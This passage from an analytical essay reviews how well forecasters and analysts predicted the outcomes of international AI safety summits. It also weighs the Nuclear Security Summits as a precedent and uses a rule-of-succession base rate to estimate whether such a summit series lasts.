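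The workshop gave a 50 per cent chance that three of the largest laboratories would jointly commit to constrain "capabilities development or deployment". In Seoul a year later, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. That fits the workshop's wording quite well, so 50 per cent may turn out to have been too low. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked about a commitment to constrain "their AI's capabilities" before 2026. The Seoul promise sets no ceiling on how capable a safe model may be, and Metaculus lists the question as resolved No, so the forecasters who said 10 per cent got a good score.

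Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023) is a series of questions written with a group of that name, which studies powerful institutions. One question about the Bletchley summit, Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit*, asked whether their commitments would be "concrete and meaningful", and it resolved No. The detailed criteria and the final probability are not available, so it is impossible to tell whether the 43 forecasters expected that result. British officials could have argued that the companies' agreement on testing was a concrete commitment, though the public had only the British government's word for it.

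Manifold's *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety commitments* used a count to avoid such judgments. It would resolve Yes if the summit cancelled or rejected at least as many commitments and proposals as it added. If the summit added none, it would still resolve Yes unless the most-read mainstream article about the summit described work on existential risk positively or neutrally. The Paris Statement cancelled nothing and added almost nothing on safety, so the result could have depended on which article was most read. Counting the company frameworks published around the deadline as new commitments would have made the answer No. One user objected that counting commitments was a poor measure of safety, and the market's creator replied that he only wanted to capture the general direction.

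Before the summit, a commenter on the same page, who claimed inside knowledge, said the organisers had invited very few safety-conscious people and kept safety out of their publicity. The comment was more informative than the 56 per cent forecast, which came from ten people betting play money.

Vague criteria may also explain why some forecasts seem inconsistent with each other. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) shows a 50 per cent chance of an agency to oversee transformative AI before 2030, with estimates ranging from 20 to 65 per cent. In June 2026 forecasters still thought this was more than 40 per cent likely, but they gave only a 12 per cent chance that the United States and China would sign any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Both figures could be right if other countries set up an agency without the United States and China,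 but it would oversee few of the leading developers. More likely, different people answered the two questions, and some imagined a much weaker agency than the IAEA.

A body can also count as surviving without remaining independent. Metaculus counted the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments founded in 2020, as active in 2026, although it had merged its work with the OECD's in 2024.

### Predictions without numbers

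The analysts who gave no probabilities were mostly right, partly because they predicted little. A week before Bletchley, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that the summit would not deliver a new international regulatory framework, and it did not. Seven weeks after the summit, *UK AI Summit will promote some global cooperation* (2023), by the consultancy Oxford Analytica, predicted that the scientific report would be influential in 2024. The report influenced researchers more than diplomats.

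In October 2023, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, made a more useful prediction: "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments" over the following year (TIME, 2023). The next edition graded the earlier predictions (Benaich, 2024). According to Learn Prompting's *State of AI Report 2024*, it marked this one as correct because governments had made voluntary commitments and taken no binding action.

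That reason is not quite accurate. In September 2024, a month before the new edition, the Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. The convention had not come into force and did not focus on frontier risk, so "limited progress" is still a fair description. But Benaich chose and graded the prediction himself, and international diplomacy makes limited progress in almost any year.

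RyanBeck (2023), in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, posed a question that is a better test of the companies. It concerned how many of the developers who published policies before the Bletchley summit would say by the end of 2024 that they intended to follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Only one developer did so. The 99 per cent forecast for that answer was made at the end, when anyone could look up the result, so it is little evidence of foresight.

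### The Nuclear Security Summits

The closest precedent for the AI summits is the Nuclear Security Summits, where leaders discussed how to keep terrorists from getting material for a nuclear bomb. President Barack Obama proposed the first in Prague in April 2009 and set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Forty-seven countries met in Washington in 2010. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

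The Nuclear Security Summits' communiqués were voluntary, like the AI declarations. But governments were also expected to bring a "house gift", a specific action of their own, and groups of countries later offered joint "gift baskets". Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left the country in March 2012. Between 2012 and 2016 the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 to 24. The summits also pressed governments to ratify a 2005 amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material, and the amendment came into force five weeks after the last summit. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the United States had been helping countries remove uranium for years, but the need for leaders to report progress by a set date probably sped it up.

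The nuclear security summits also had familiar weaknesses. They barely touched military programmes, which held most of the world's weapons-usable material. Russia, which had the largest stock, announced in 2014 that it would skip the next summit, after its relations with the West had collapsed over Crimea. The series ended in 2016, the last full year of Obama's presidency. The leaders left plans for five existing organisations, including the IAEA and Interpol, and some governments formed a contact group to continue the work.

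AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to take over such plans. AI companies also have to test every new model, whereas a country is finished once it ships out its uranium. However, the AI series has not depended on one leader. It continued after Sunak left office and has hosts until 2028.

The nuclear summits did not continue past a fourth meeting. This single case supports only a very rough base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases. The estimated chance that a similar series will continue past a fourth meeting is therefore (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 33 per cent. This assumes that every possible rate was equally likely beforehand, and the 90 per cent range is about 3 to 78 per cent.

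The estimate also depends on what counts as success. If success means that officials continued the work after the summits ended, the same case gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 per cent. Adding the G7 and the G20, which both still meet, would raise the estimate for continued summits to 60 per cent, but they probably don't belong in the comparison because they are groups of large economies whose meetings cover many subjects.
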